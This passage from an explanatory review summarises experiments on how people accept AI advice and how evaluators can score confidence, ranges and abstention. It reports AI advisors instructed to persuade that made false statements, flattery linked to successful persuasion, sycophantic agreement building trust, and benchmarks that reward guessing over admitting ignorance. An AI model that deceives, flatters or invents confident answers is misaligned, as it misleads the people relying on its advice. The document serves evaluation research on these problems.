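| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: static hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: static hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
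| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, the 123 participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. This feedback made them warier of advisors that had been wrong, but an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them on the final question. They had felt least sure about that question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that 40% would have switched by chance. The conversations did not make people more accurate on it, since 51% were right before and 47% afterwards.

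Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 people and no feedback, and the advisor's record made no difference. Because the two experiments took place at different times, Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by ending with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, the advisor that had always been right talked 67% of people out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the advisor that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

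That last difference is not statistically significant, so it does not show that people prefer bad advisors. With 97 people in the comparison, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so a good record might still help a little without feedback. But the experiment rules out an effect anywhere near the 46 points found with feedback.

Some people in Experiment 3 saw a static hint, a single message that gave the answer without reasons. Conversations persuaded 42% of people overall, while hints persuaded 17%. But feedback about the advisor's record affected responses to hints and conversations in much the same way. So people may have learned only whether the advisor's answer was a good clue, without the conversation building any special trust.

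For Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and assigned 263 of them an advisor, which was either an AI or another participant given the same instructions to persuade. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people finished with the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. In first conversations where the advisor disagreed, the AI persuaded 83% of people, compared with 50% for human advisors. After that, a good record helped the AI advisors but had no clear effect for the human ones. The human advisors may have weakened the effect of a good record by explaining right answers badly, since they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with 5% for the AI.

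Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting AI advisors and lose that trust when feedback exposes errors. But in everyday use, feedback often comes late or never. Someone who changes jobs on an assistant's advice may not know for a year whether the move was a good idea, and even then may not know how much the advice affected the result.

### When correct advice had an advantage

On the final questions in Experiment 1, the AI persuaded 76% of people when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be chance. Experiment 2 also found no advantage for the truth on the final question. In Experiment 4, where people were more confident in their first answers, human advisors persuaded 65% when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of statistical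 significance.

To find out why the results varied, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 AI conversations from the four experiments. They used only first and final conversations in which the advisor disagreed with the participant, so that the advisor's track record could not explain any difference between true and false advice. The AI persuaded 81% of people when its answer was true and 71% when it was false. This gap grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%.

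Nearly all of this came from people who had been right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's predicted success in misleading them fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who had been wrong, its predicted success in correcting them fell only from 83% to 77%. Correct static hints had no advantage over wrong ones, even among confident people, so people may notice the weakness of a false position only when the advisor has to argue for it.

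This protects people least when they most need advice. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who generally enjoy thinking hard were harder to persuade, but people who said they knew more about a subject were not.

Part of the truth advantage may also come from the AI conceding more often when it argued for a falsehood. It abandoned its position in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for the truth. Few of the 677 pooled conversations included a concession. Without them, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained.

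Even people who resisted false advice did not seem to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But by the fifth conversation, participants were no warier of an advisor that had been wrong every time.

### How far these results extend

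The rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Without feedback, the always-wrong advisor persuaded 89% of people on questions they were unsure about and 48% on questions they were confidently right about, so neither figure estimates how often assistants mislead people in general. Such an estimate requires questions that cover the range of confidence real users have. The questions were also science puzzles with little at stake, whereas people deciding whether to leave a job or a partner have stronger feelings and know things that the assistant doesn't.

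The evidence about a lack of feedback comes entirely from psychology students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. They received course credit but no reward for correct answers, and people with something to lose might check the advice more carefully. Experiment 4 used a broader sample but gave everyone feedback.

The instruction to persuade is probably the biggest difference from ordinary use. When the AI argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations, although it was usually capable of giving the right answer. An ordinary assistant gives more right answers than wrong ones, and most of its mistakes are unintentional. It may express doubt, which could make its wrong advice less persuasive, or it may argue more coherently for an error it hasn't detected. The instruction also makes the truth advantage harder to interpret, because the true answer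 was generally the one the model would have given anyway, and it may argue better for that answer for this reason alone. An evaluator can avoid these problems by collecting right and wrong answers that the assistant gave under normal instructions and testing how users respond to them.

### Learning an advisor's accuracy without feedback

Earlier research had found that people can learn which advisors are accurate even if nobody tells them the answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) asked 46 people to judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. The researchers set the difficulty so that people were right about 70% of the time. Four virtual advisors each gave advice about 100 times. Two were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. The more accurate advisors had more influence, both on people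 who received feedback on each answer and on those who did not.

Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people use their own answers as a substitute for feedback. If a person is right with probability a, an advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisors on 62% of questions and the worse ones on 54%, a difference small enough to miss. On questions where the person is sure, and right 95% of the time, they will agree with the better advisors on 77% and the worse ones on 59%. People can therefore learn much more about an advisor's quality from whether it agrees with their confident answers.

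Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could not use this method. They had only four conversations before the final one, the advisor agreed with them in two of those regardless of its track record, and their confident answers to those questions were wrong half the time. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Users of a real assistant may learn something from how often it agrees with them about things they know well, particularly over hundreds of conversations.

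They may also learn the wrong thing, because the method fails when the advisor shares the user's errors. In another experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. One advisor was right 80% of the time and agreed with the participant 60% of the time, while another was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. Without feedback, people rated the advisors who agreed with them as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy did affect how far people moved towards the advice, but agreement affected it more. Even people who received feedback were swayed more by advisors who agreed with them. A sycophantic assistant could also gain trust by agreeing with its users.

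### Testing advice that is not a choice between two answers

When someone asks for a plan, they can follow parts of the advice and ignore the rest. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. Some received a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed an important step. The researchers measured reliance by how closely each person's plan resembled the AI's text. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook the missing step. Since everyone chose how much to rely on the text, careless people may also have been more inclined to copy it.

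Every AI plan in these experiments had a step missing, so the results cannot show whether people follow a complete plan more closely than an incomplete one. An evaluator could test this by giving half the users the complete plan and half the incomplete one, then comparing how closely each group follows its plan and counting how many people in the second group add the missing step.

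## How confidence, precision and length change what users accept

Two answers can recommend the same thing and still differ in how many people follow them. So if users follow one assistant more than another, the cause may be its recommendations or its wording. Four features of wording are easy to confuse: how confident the answer sounds, how precise its numbers are, how concrete its recommended action is, and how long it is.

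| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Replace it. You'll save about 300 dollars a year. |
| More confident | Replace it. I'm certain you'll save about 300 dollars a year. |
| More precise | Replace it. You'll save about 312 dollars a year. |
| More concrete | Replace it. Ask two installers for quotes this week. You'll save about 300 dollars a year. |
| Longer | Replace it. You'll save about 300 dollars a year, because (a paragraph on how old boilers waste heat). |

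Confidence, precision and length can vary separately. An advisor can give an exact figure while admitting it is a guess, or write a long answer that never tells the homeowner what to do next.

To test one feature, an experimenter writes a recommendation, changes only that feature, and randomly assigns people to the versions. But changing only one feature is hard. The concrete version above is also longer, and the longer version adds a reason as well as words. Changing 300 to 312 also raises the estimate slightly, so the exact figures should fall below the round number as often as above it. The experimenter also has to test wrong recommendations to see whether the feature changes the truth advantage or only uptake.

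### Confident advisors

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matched how often their forecasts came true. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. The advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed to the students and, in the third experiment, how often the students thought the advisors had correctly predicted a stock's direction.

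Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for people's assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. The assumption is reasonable if advisors are more confident when they have better evidence, but it fails with an advisor who sounds sure of everything. The rival calibration hypothesis predicts that people trust advisors whose confidence matches their accuracy, and that a confident advisor loses more credibility by being wrong than a hesitant one does.

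Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested both ideas by asking 184 people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each first guess, a fictional advisor gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for confident advisors and 30% for unconfident ones. For the first five photographs, the advisor was either always right or always wrong, and participants then learned the true weight. For the last five, every advisor was right but gave no confidence level, and participants got no feedback.

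Confidence raised the credibility ratings of advisors who had been right (4.00 out of 5, against 3.67 for unconfident ones) and lowered those of advisors who had been wrong (2.23 against 2.84). But it had no detectable effect on how far people moved towards the advice. People gave a weight of 0.84 to advisors who had been right and 0.54 to those who had been wrong. The measure may have hidden a loss of influence, however, because Sah and colleagues counted movement in either direction as persuasion, so someone who moved away from a discredited advisor's estimate would score as persuaded.

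In a second experiment with 377 people, finding out whether the advisor was right was free, required giving up one of their lottery tickets, or was not possible. The table gives the average weight of advice.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Costs a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When feedback was free, accuracy had a clear effect (0.82 for advisors who were right and 0.53 for those who were wrong), while the difference between confident and unconfident advisors could be due to chance. Without feedback, confidence made a large difference and accuracy made none (0.77 for advisors who were right and 0.79 for those who were wrong).

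Both ideas can hold because confidence raises uptake when people cannot see the advisor's errors, and accuracy matters more when they can see them easily. Even a small cost for feedback was enough to restore the effect of confidence. Confident advisors also discouraged people from checking. Among people with a confident advisor, 35% ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people needed feedback before they became warier of an AI advisor that was always wrong.

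### Exact numbers and ranges

Giving an exact number can make an advisor seem confident, even if they don't say how confident they are. In an experiment described in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates read answers such as "2,611 miles" or "2,600 miles" and judged the people who gave more exact figures to be more confident.

Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested whether precision also raises uptake. Research on anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen, suggested that uptake might either keep rising with precision or fall once the numbers became implausibly exact. With 195 participants, they found that uptake rose with precision, though not at every step, and they found no fall at the highest precision. People who thought the advice was better also followed it more,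 which fits the idea that they took precision as a sign of quality. But the experimenters did not vary perceived quality separately, so they could not show that it caused the uptake.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, found that people were more likely to follow advice that included a range, although we might expect the opposite if people reward precision. In 12 studies with 17,615 people, participants made a prediction, such as the total points in an upcoming football game, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human advisor. Some saw only the best guess, for example 45 points. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's for a cash bonus. The table gives the share who chose the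 advisor's prediction in five of the studies and, for the Covid-19 study, the weight of advice.

| Prediction | Best guess only | With an interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points for one team in basketball games | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Hits in baseball games | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Hits in baseball games, with random advice | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Points in football games (largest study) | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Preferences of 100 survey respondents | 34.8% | 40.6% |
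| US deaths from Covid-19 by a later date | 0.48 | 0.52 |

In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed advice more when it included an interval, and the difference was significant in seven. The usual difference was about 3 percentage points. In three of the baseball studies, some participants first saw the advisor's earlier forecasts beside the true results, but this did not change the effect of the interval.

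Intervals also made bad advice more persuasive. In the study with random baseball advice, participants' own predictions were better than the advisor's, yet more people switched to the advisor's prediction when it included an interval. Another study gave some people sensible forecasts and others random ones. People chose the sensible forecasts about 8 percentage points more often, but Gaertig and Simmons found no sign that adding an interval widened this gap.

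These findings are compatible with the precision effect because the two experiments varied different things. Schultze and Loschelder varied how exact the best guess was, while Gaertig and Simmons kept it the same and added information about its likely error. An advisor can do both, for example by estimating a saving of 312 dollars and adding that it will probably be between 250 and 370. An exact figure and a range with a stated probability may both suggest a careful calculation. In the study of survey preferences, people rated the same best guesses as slightly more accurate when they came with an interval (about 5.7 on a nine-point scale, against 5.4).

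People can also use a range to judge whether their own answer is plausible. In the Covid-19 study, the interval raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 among people whose first guess fell outside it, but lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37 among those whose guess fell inside. In the other studies, too, the effect was usually larger for guesses outside the interval. A range may lower uptake if most users already have reasonable answers, so an evaluator should record how many users do.

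The studies also made different comparisons. Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that gave a range with advice that didn't mention uncertainty, while Sah and colleagues compared an advisor who was 95% confident with one who was 30% confident. So the studies of intervals do not show that people prefer a less confident advisor to a more confident one. In the study of survey preferences, a 95% interval was as persuasive as a narrower 75% interval (40.8% and 40.6%). But both intervals described the same uncertainty, because a range must be wider to be more likely to contain the answer, so people might respond differently to an advisor who knew less.

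People's estimates can also depend on whether an advisor expresses uncertainty in words or numbers. In Strueder and Windschitl's *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (2024), participants received forecasts from two scouts about hypothetical tennis matches. Two verbal forecasts, such as "rather likely", generally led to estimates closer to certainty than two percentages did. An experiment on confidence should therefore use the same format throughout, unless it is testing format.

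### What people believe about AI answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in AI answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those answers, which users normally don't see. The researchers had the models explain their answers, showed people each question and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The experiments had 301 participants and used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

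Steyvers and colleagues tested how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by pairing each kind and counting how often the right answer had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities gave 75% to 78%, while the confidence of people who read the ordinary explanations gave about 59% to 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

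That overestimate may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. People used to better answers could easily expect too much. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A second experiment varied the wording ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. More confident wording and longer explanations both made people more confident in the answers, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, and the researchers found moderate evidence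 that length made no difference to this. Comparing long explanations with short ones is the better test of length, because going from no explanation to a short one also adds reasons.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if an assistant's wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only people's responses to answers where it did, such as when someone had read "I am not sure" about an answer with a low probability. In these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This simulation used existing responses, so it does not show how people would react to an assistant that always worded its answers this way.

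The matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants didn't know enough to improve on the models' answers. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps much more if the person can look it up or ask someone else.

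Matching an assistant's wording to the model's confidence helps users only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found that they were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An assistant that faithfully reported such confidence would still mislead users on hard questions, where they most need a warning.

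### Newer tests of hedging, detail and length

Experiments in 2026 give more evidence about how hedging, or expressing doubt, affects whether people accept right and wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person described the piece they wanted, and an AI model chose a piece and placed it out of the person's sight. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who decided whether to accept each move or step in. The AI's message varied between versions, but the moves stayed the same.

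| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Truth advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| With the description, and a hedge on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| With the description, and a hedge when the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 |

The description comes close to testing the effect of concreteness. It added only about five words and hardly affected how often people accepted right moves, but it helped them catch many more wrong ones. They could compare the piece in the description with the one requested, whereas someone asking for advice often has no such standard. The description also reported what the AI had done, while concrete advice tells a person what to do. A specific plan might make bad advice easier to spot, or it might just make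 it easier to follow.

The hedges on wrong moves worked well because the researchers knew which moves were wrong. A real assistant would have to hedge based on its own uncertainty, as in the last row of the table. Those hedges did more harm than good, reducing acceptance of right moves by 18.5 points and of wrong moves by only 6.9, compared with the description alone.

Poorly placed hedges would do more harm with a more accurate model. Only about 36% of the moves in the study were right. People made the correct decision on about 56% of moves with the description alone and 54% with the model's own hedges. If 80% of the moves had been right, and people had accepted right moves and wrong moves at the same rates as in the study, those figures would have been 71% and 58%.

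Other ways of displaying uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the words or word fragments a model produces, increased agreement with the AI. The researchers suggest that such marks can raise acceptance without helping people find errors. Marking uncertainty on relations did not increase agreement, but it led people to check fewer outside sources.

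Explanations can also make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but *PaperTrail* (2026) reports, from earlier user studies it summarizes, that sources people could check helped reduce reliance on wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on exam problems that participants probably could not solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers in this table come from the published accuracy figures.

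| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the model's full reasoning were right just as often overall (60.4%) as those who saw the two-sided arguments. Each group had only 25 people, too few to rank the kinds of explanation reliably. The results suggest that arguments against an answer are worth testing further.

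Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested the effect of length by asking 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 answers of 42 to 150 words. People caught an estimated 54% of errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But the short, medium and long answers responded to different questions, and only seven of the 15 contained errors, so a few easily spotted errors could explain the result.

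Length may affect what people believe more than what they do. In Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, people found the much wordier AI advisors more convincing, but donations did not differ significantly. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's moral advice influenced people even when it gave no reasons.

### Controlling the wording in an evaluation

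An evaluator comparing two assistants should control all four features, for example by having an editor rewrite both assistants' answers to about the same length, with similar wording about confidence, the same rounding of numbers and equally specific steps. The editor should also make the tone similar, since Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. If users originally followed one assistant more but follow both equally after the rewriting, the difference probably came from the wording. The evaluator should still test the original answers, because users will see those.

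Evaluators need large samples to detect small effects. If each person made one choice, an evaluator would need about 3,800 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in uptake from 30% to 33%, which is about the size of the effect in Gaertig and Simmons' largest study. A test with 100 people per version would usually miss this effect, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the versions have the same uptake.

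An assistant can admit uncertainty without making users less likely to follow its advice, provided it still gives a best guess and a reasonable range. It could tell the homeowner that a new boiler would probably save about 300 dollars a year, and almost certainly between 200 and 400. The homeowner would still have a figure to plan with, and if they had expected to save 900, they would see that their guess was far too high. If the assistant says only "I'm not sure", they have less to act on and are likely to trust the answer less. Lower trust is useful if the answer is probably wrong, but an assistant that adds the phrase to every answer will also discourage people from following good advice.

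Gaertig and Simmons based most of their ranges on past results or published forecasts, but an assistant can make up a range that only looks careful. Since a range can make even random advice more persuasive, an evaluator also needs to check how often the true answer falls inside the assistant's ranges.

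## Scoring confidence and detail without rewarding false precision

An evaluator who checks only whether the truth falls inside an assistant's ranges will reward vagueness, because the assistant can always pass by making its ranges enormous. Most tests of language models instead reward false precision, meaning detail or certainty beyond what the assistant's evidence supports, because a lucky guess gets full marks and an honest "I don't know" gets none. A better score gives an assistant the best result when its confidence and detail match its evidence. Statisticians found such scores for probabilities and ranges decades ago, and researchers are now adapting them to ordinary prose.

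### When guessing pays

On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so a model scores higher on average by guessing, however unsure it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps to explain why models still invent facts after training meant to prevent it, since developers try to raise these scores. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four benchmarks, including widely used tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and none of them gives credit for it either.

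WildBench was the exception among the ten. It is also the closest to advice, because it uses real conversations with users. A language model grades each response from 1 to 10. The instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair response with some problems, such as factual errors, and 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user solve the problem. An assistant that admits it doesn't know could therefore score lower than one that makes something up.

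The choice of scoring rule can reverse how two models rank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). The last three rows of the table give points per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's results.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
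| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with 1 point off per error | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score with 3 points off per error | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, even though it gave wrong answers nearly four times as often. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8%, against 20.2%), so its lower original score came from declining to answer rather than from being less able to answer correctly.

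### Choosing a penalty for errors

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than L. If the evaluator wants answering to pay only when the model's confidence exceeds some threshold t, the penalty should be

L = t/(1 − t)

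A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%.

For advice, the confidence threshold for answering should depend on the stakes. Suppose a tenant asks whether they may withhold rent until the landlord fixes the heating. A right answer saves them a 50-dollar consultation, and a wrong one costs them 450 dollars in fees. Answering helps on average only if the chance of being right exceeds 450/(450 + 50) = 90%, so the penalty for a wrong answer should be 9 times the reward for a right one. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm ideal but impractical, because the harm varies with the problem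 and the user. They propose stating the scoring rule, including the penalty for errors, in the question instead.

They tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. When the questions didn't state the rule, this technique lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, although its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated the rule, the technique (adapted to pick the better answer when there was no penalty) raised scores at every penalty. Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than always answering "I don't know".

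Real users seldom announce a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so an evaluator should also test questions without one.

### Checking that a model responds to the penalty

A model that often declines may not be responding to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have increased that share, lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. One model declined up to 40% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one.

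The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, so the problem may be worse in small models. Moon recommends reporting how often a model declines, which questions it answers, and whether changing the threshold changes those decisions.

An evaluator can also collect the model's confidence and apply the threshold afterwards. Moon did this after adjusting the confidence figures to match accuracy on the same kinds of question. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50% and 4% at a threshold of 90%. But when Moon took the adjustment from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the models did worse at a threshold of 75% than if they had declined every question. An evaluator who finds that an assistant's confidence is accurate on tax questions should therefore not assume the same for questions about medicines.

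Some newer benchmarks penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which tests factual knowledge in professional and academic fields, scores a wrong answer lower than declining to answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the right answer from multiple-choice questions, so declining is the only good response. People asking for advice can also present only bad options, such as two loans they can't afford. The benchmark's stated rule gives 4 points for a right answer and takes off 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. Since the model isn't told that the right answer is missing, it should guess whenever its confidence in an option exceeds 11%, 20% or 33%, depending on the penalty. These thresholds are low for advice, and a model could follow the rule sensibly and still choose a wrong option.

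### Scoring stated probabilities

Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined ignores the difference between "probably" and "certainly". If the assistant gives a probability for each claim, an evaluator can score the claim by its squared error, also called the Brier score. This is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

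Suppose an assistant makes many claims of a kind that is true 70% of the time. Its average score depends on the probability it states:

- if it says 95%: 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725
- if it says 70%: 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21

More generally, if the claims are true with probability q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The assistant cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the matter is. It can only reduce (p − q)², which is zero when its stated probability p equals the true probability q. A score that gives the best expected result for honest probabilities is called a proper scoring rule. This one penalizes too little confidence as much as too much, so if the true probability is 70%, saying 45% has the same expected penalty (0.2725) as saying 95%.

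A small change to the formula can remove this property. If the evaluator uses the plain distance between p and y instead of its square, the expected score for the same claims is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. Saying 70% now gives an expected score of 0.42 and saying 100% gives a better score of 0.30, so the assistant does best by claiming to be certain.

Evaluators often report calibration, but on its own it can make an uninformative assistant look good. Suppose half of an assistant's claims come from a group that is true 90% of the time, and half from a group that is true 50% of the time. If it reports 70% confidence in every claim, it is perfectly calibrated overall but doesn't help users tell the two groups apart. Its Brier score is 0.21, worse than the 0.17 it would get by reporting 90% for the first group and 50% for the second. Kalai and colleagues give the more extreme example of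 a model that has no calibration error because it is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence.

Evaluators also need a rule for refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses four-option questions, treats a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests forecasts on prediction-market questions, makes its scores easier to interpret by giving reference points, such as 0.25 for saying 50% every time. It also reports how many of the predictions above a chosen confidence level were wrong. This matters for advice because people are most likely to act on confident answers without checking them.

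Squared error works for scoring confidence in claims that can eventually be shown to be true or false. Percentages attached to moral verdicts need separate treatment because no later event will show whether the verdicts were right.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Questions such as "How long will it take?" call for a range, and a wider range is more likely to be right but less useful. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, call this a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one of their studies, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, knowing that the answer was 159. About 90% preferred "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", although only the wider range contained the answer.

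That preference is reasonable, since "50 to 300" is too wide to be much use and "140 to 150" is nearly right. But it gives advisors a reason to be too precise. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, point out that listeners can reward an informative answer at once but learn only later whether it was accurate. The researchers asked 43 students for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, and only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the typical student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with little knowledge often gave more precise answers than their confidence justified, in order to be informative. They could avoid this when they were allowed to answer "don't know".

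Yaniv and Foster judge an error relative to the precision the advisor claimed. They divide the distance between the truth and the middle of the advisor's range by the range's width. If the true value is 159, "120 to 140" scores 29/20, or about 1.5, while "130 to 132" scores 28/2 = 14. The middle of the narrower range is slightly closer to the truth, but its error is far larger relative to the precision claimed. This ratio is useful for describing overprecision, but it would be a poor target for an assistant, which could always lower it by widening the range.

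The interval score, also called the Winkler score, charges for width as well. For a 90% range from L to U, it is

score = (U − L) + 20 × (distance from the range to the true value, if the value falls outside)

Lower scores are better. The multiplier of 20 is 2/α, where α is the share of outcomes the range is supposed to miss, here 0.1. For an 80% range, the multiplier is 10.

With this multiplier, the honest range scores best. Moving the upper end out by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty for a miss by 20 times as much whenever the true value lies beyond it. Widening therefore improves the score on average as long as the chance of exceeding the upper end is more than 1 in 20. The same is true of the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

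Suppose a couple asks how long their renovation will take, and the evidence supports a normal distribution with a mean of 20 weeks and a standard deviation of 3 weeks. The table compares four answers the assistant could give, each as a 90% range.

| Range in weeks | Chance of containing the true time | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.1 to 24.9 | 90% | 9.8 | 2.6 | 12.4 |
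| 18 to 22 | 50% | 4.0 | 18.1 | 22.1 |
| 19.5 to 20.5 | 13% | 1.0 | 38.5 | 39.5 |
| 8 to 32 | over 99.9% | 24.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 |

The one-week range scores worst because the actual time usually falls outside it, and the range of 8 to 32 weeks loses points for being so wide. As a 90% range, "18 to 22 weeks" scores nearly as badly as "8 to 32", though it may look like the most helpful answer to the couple.

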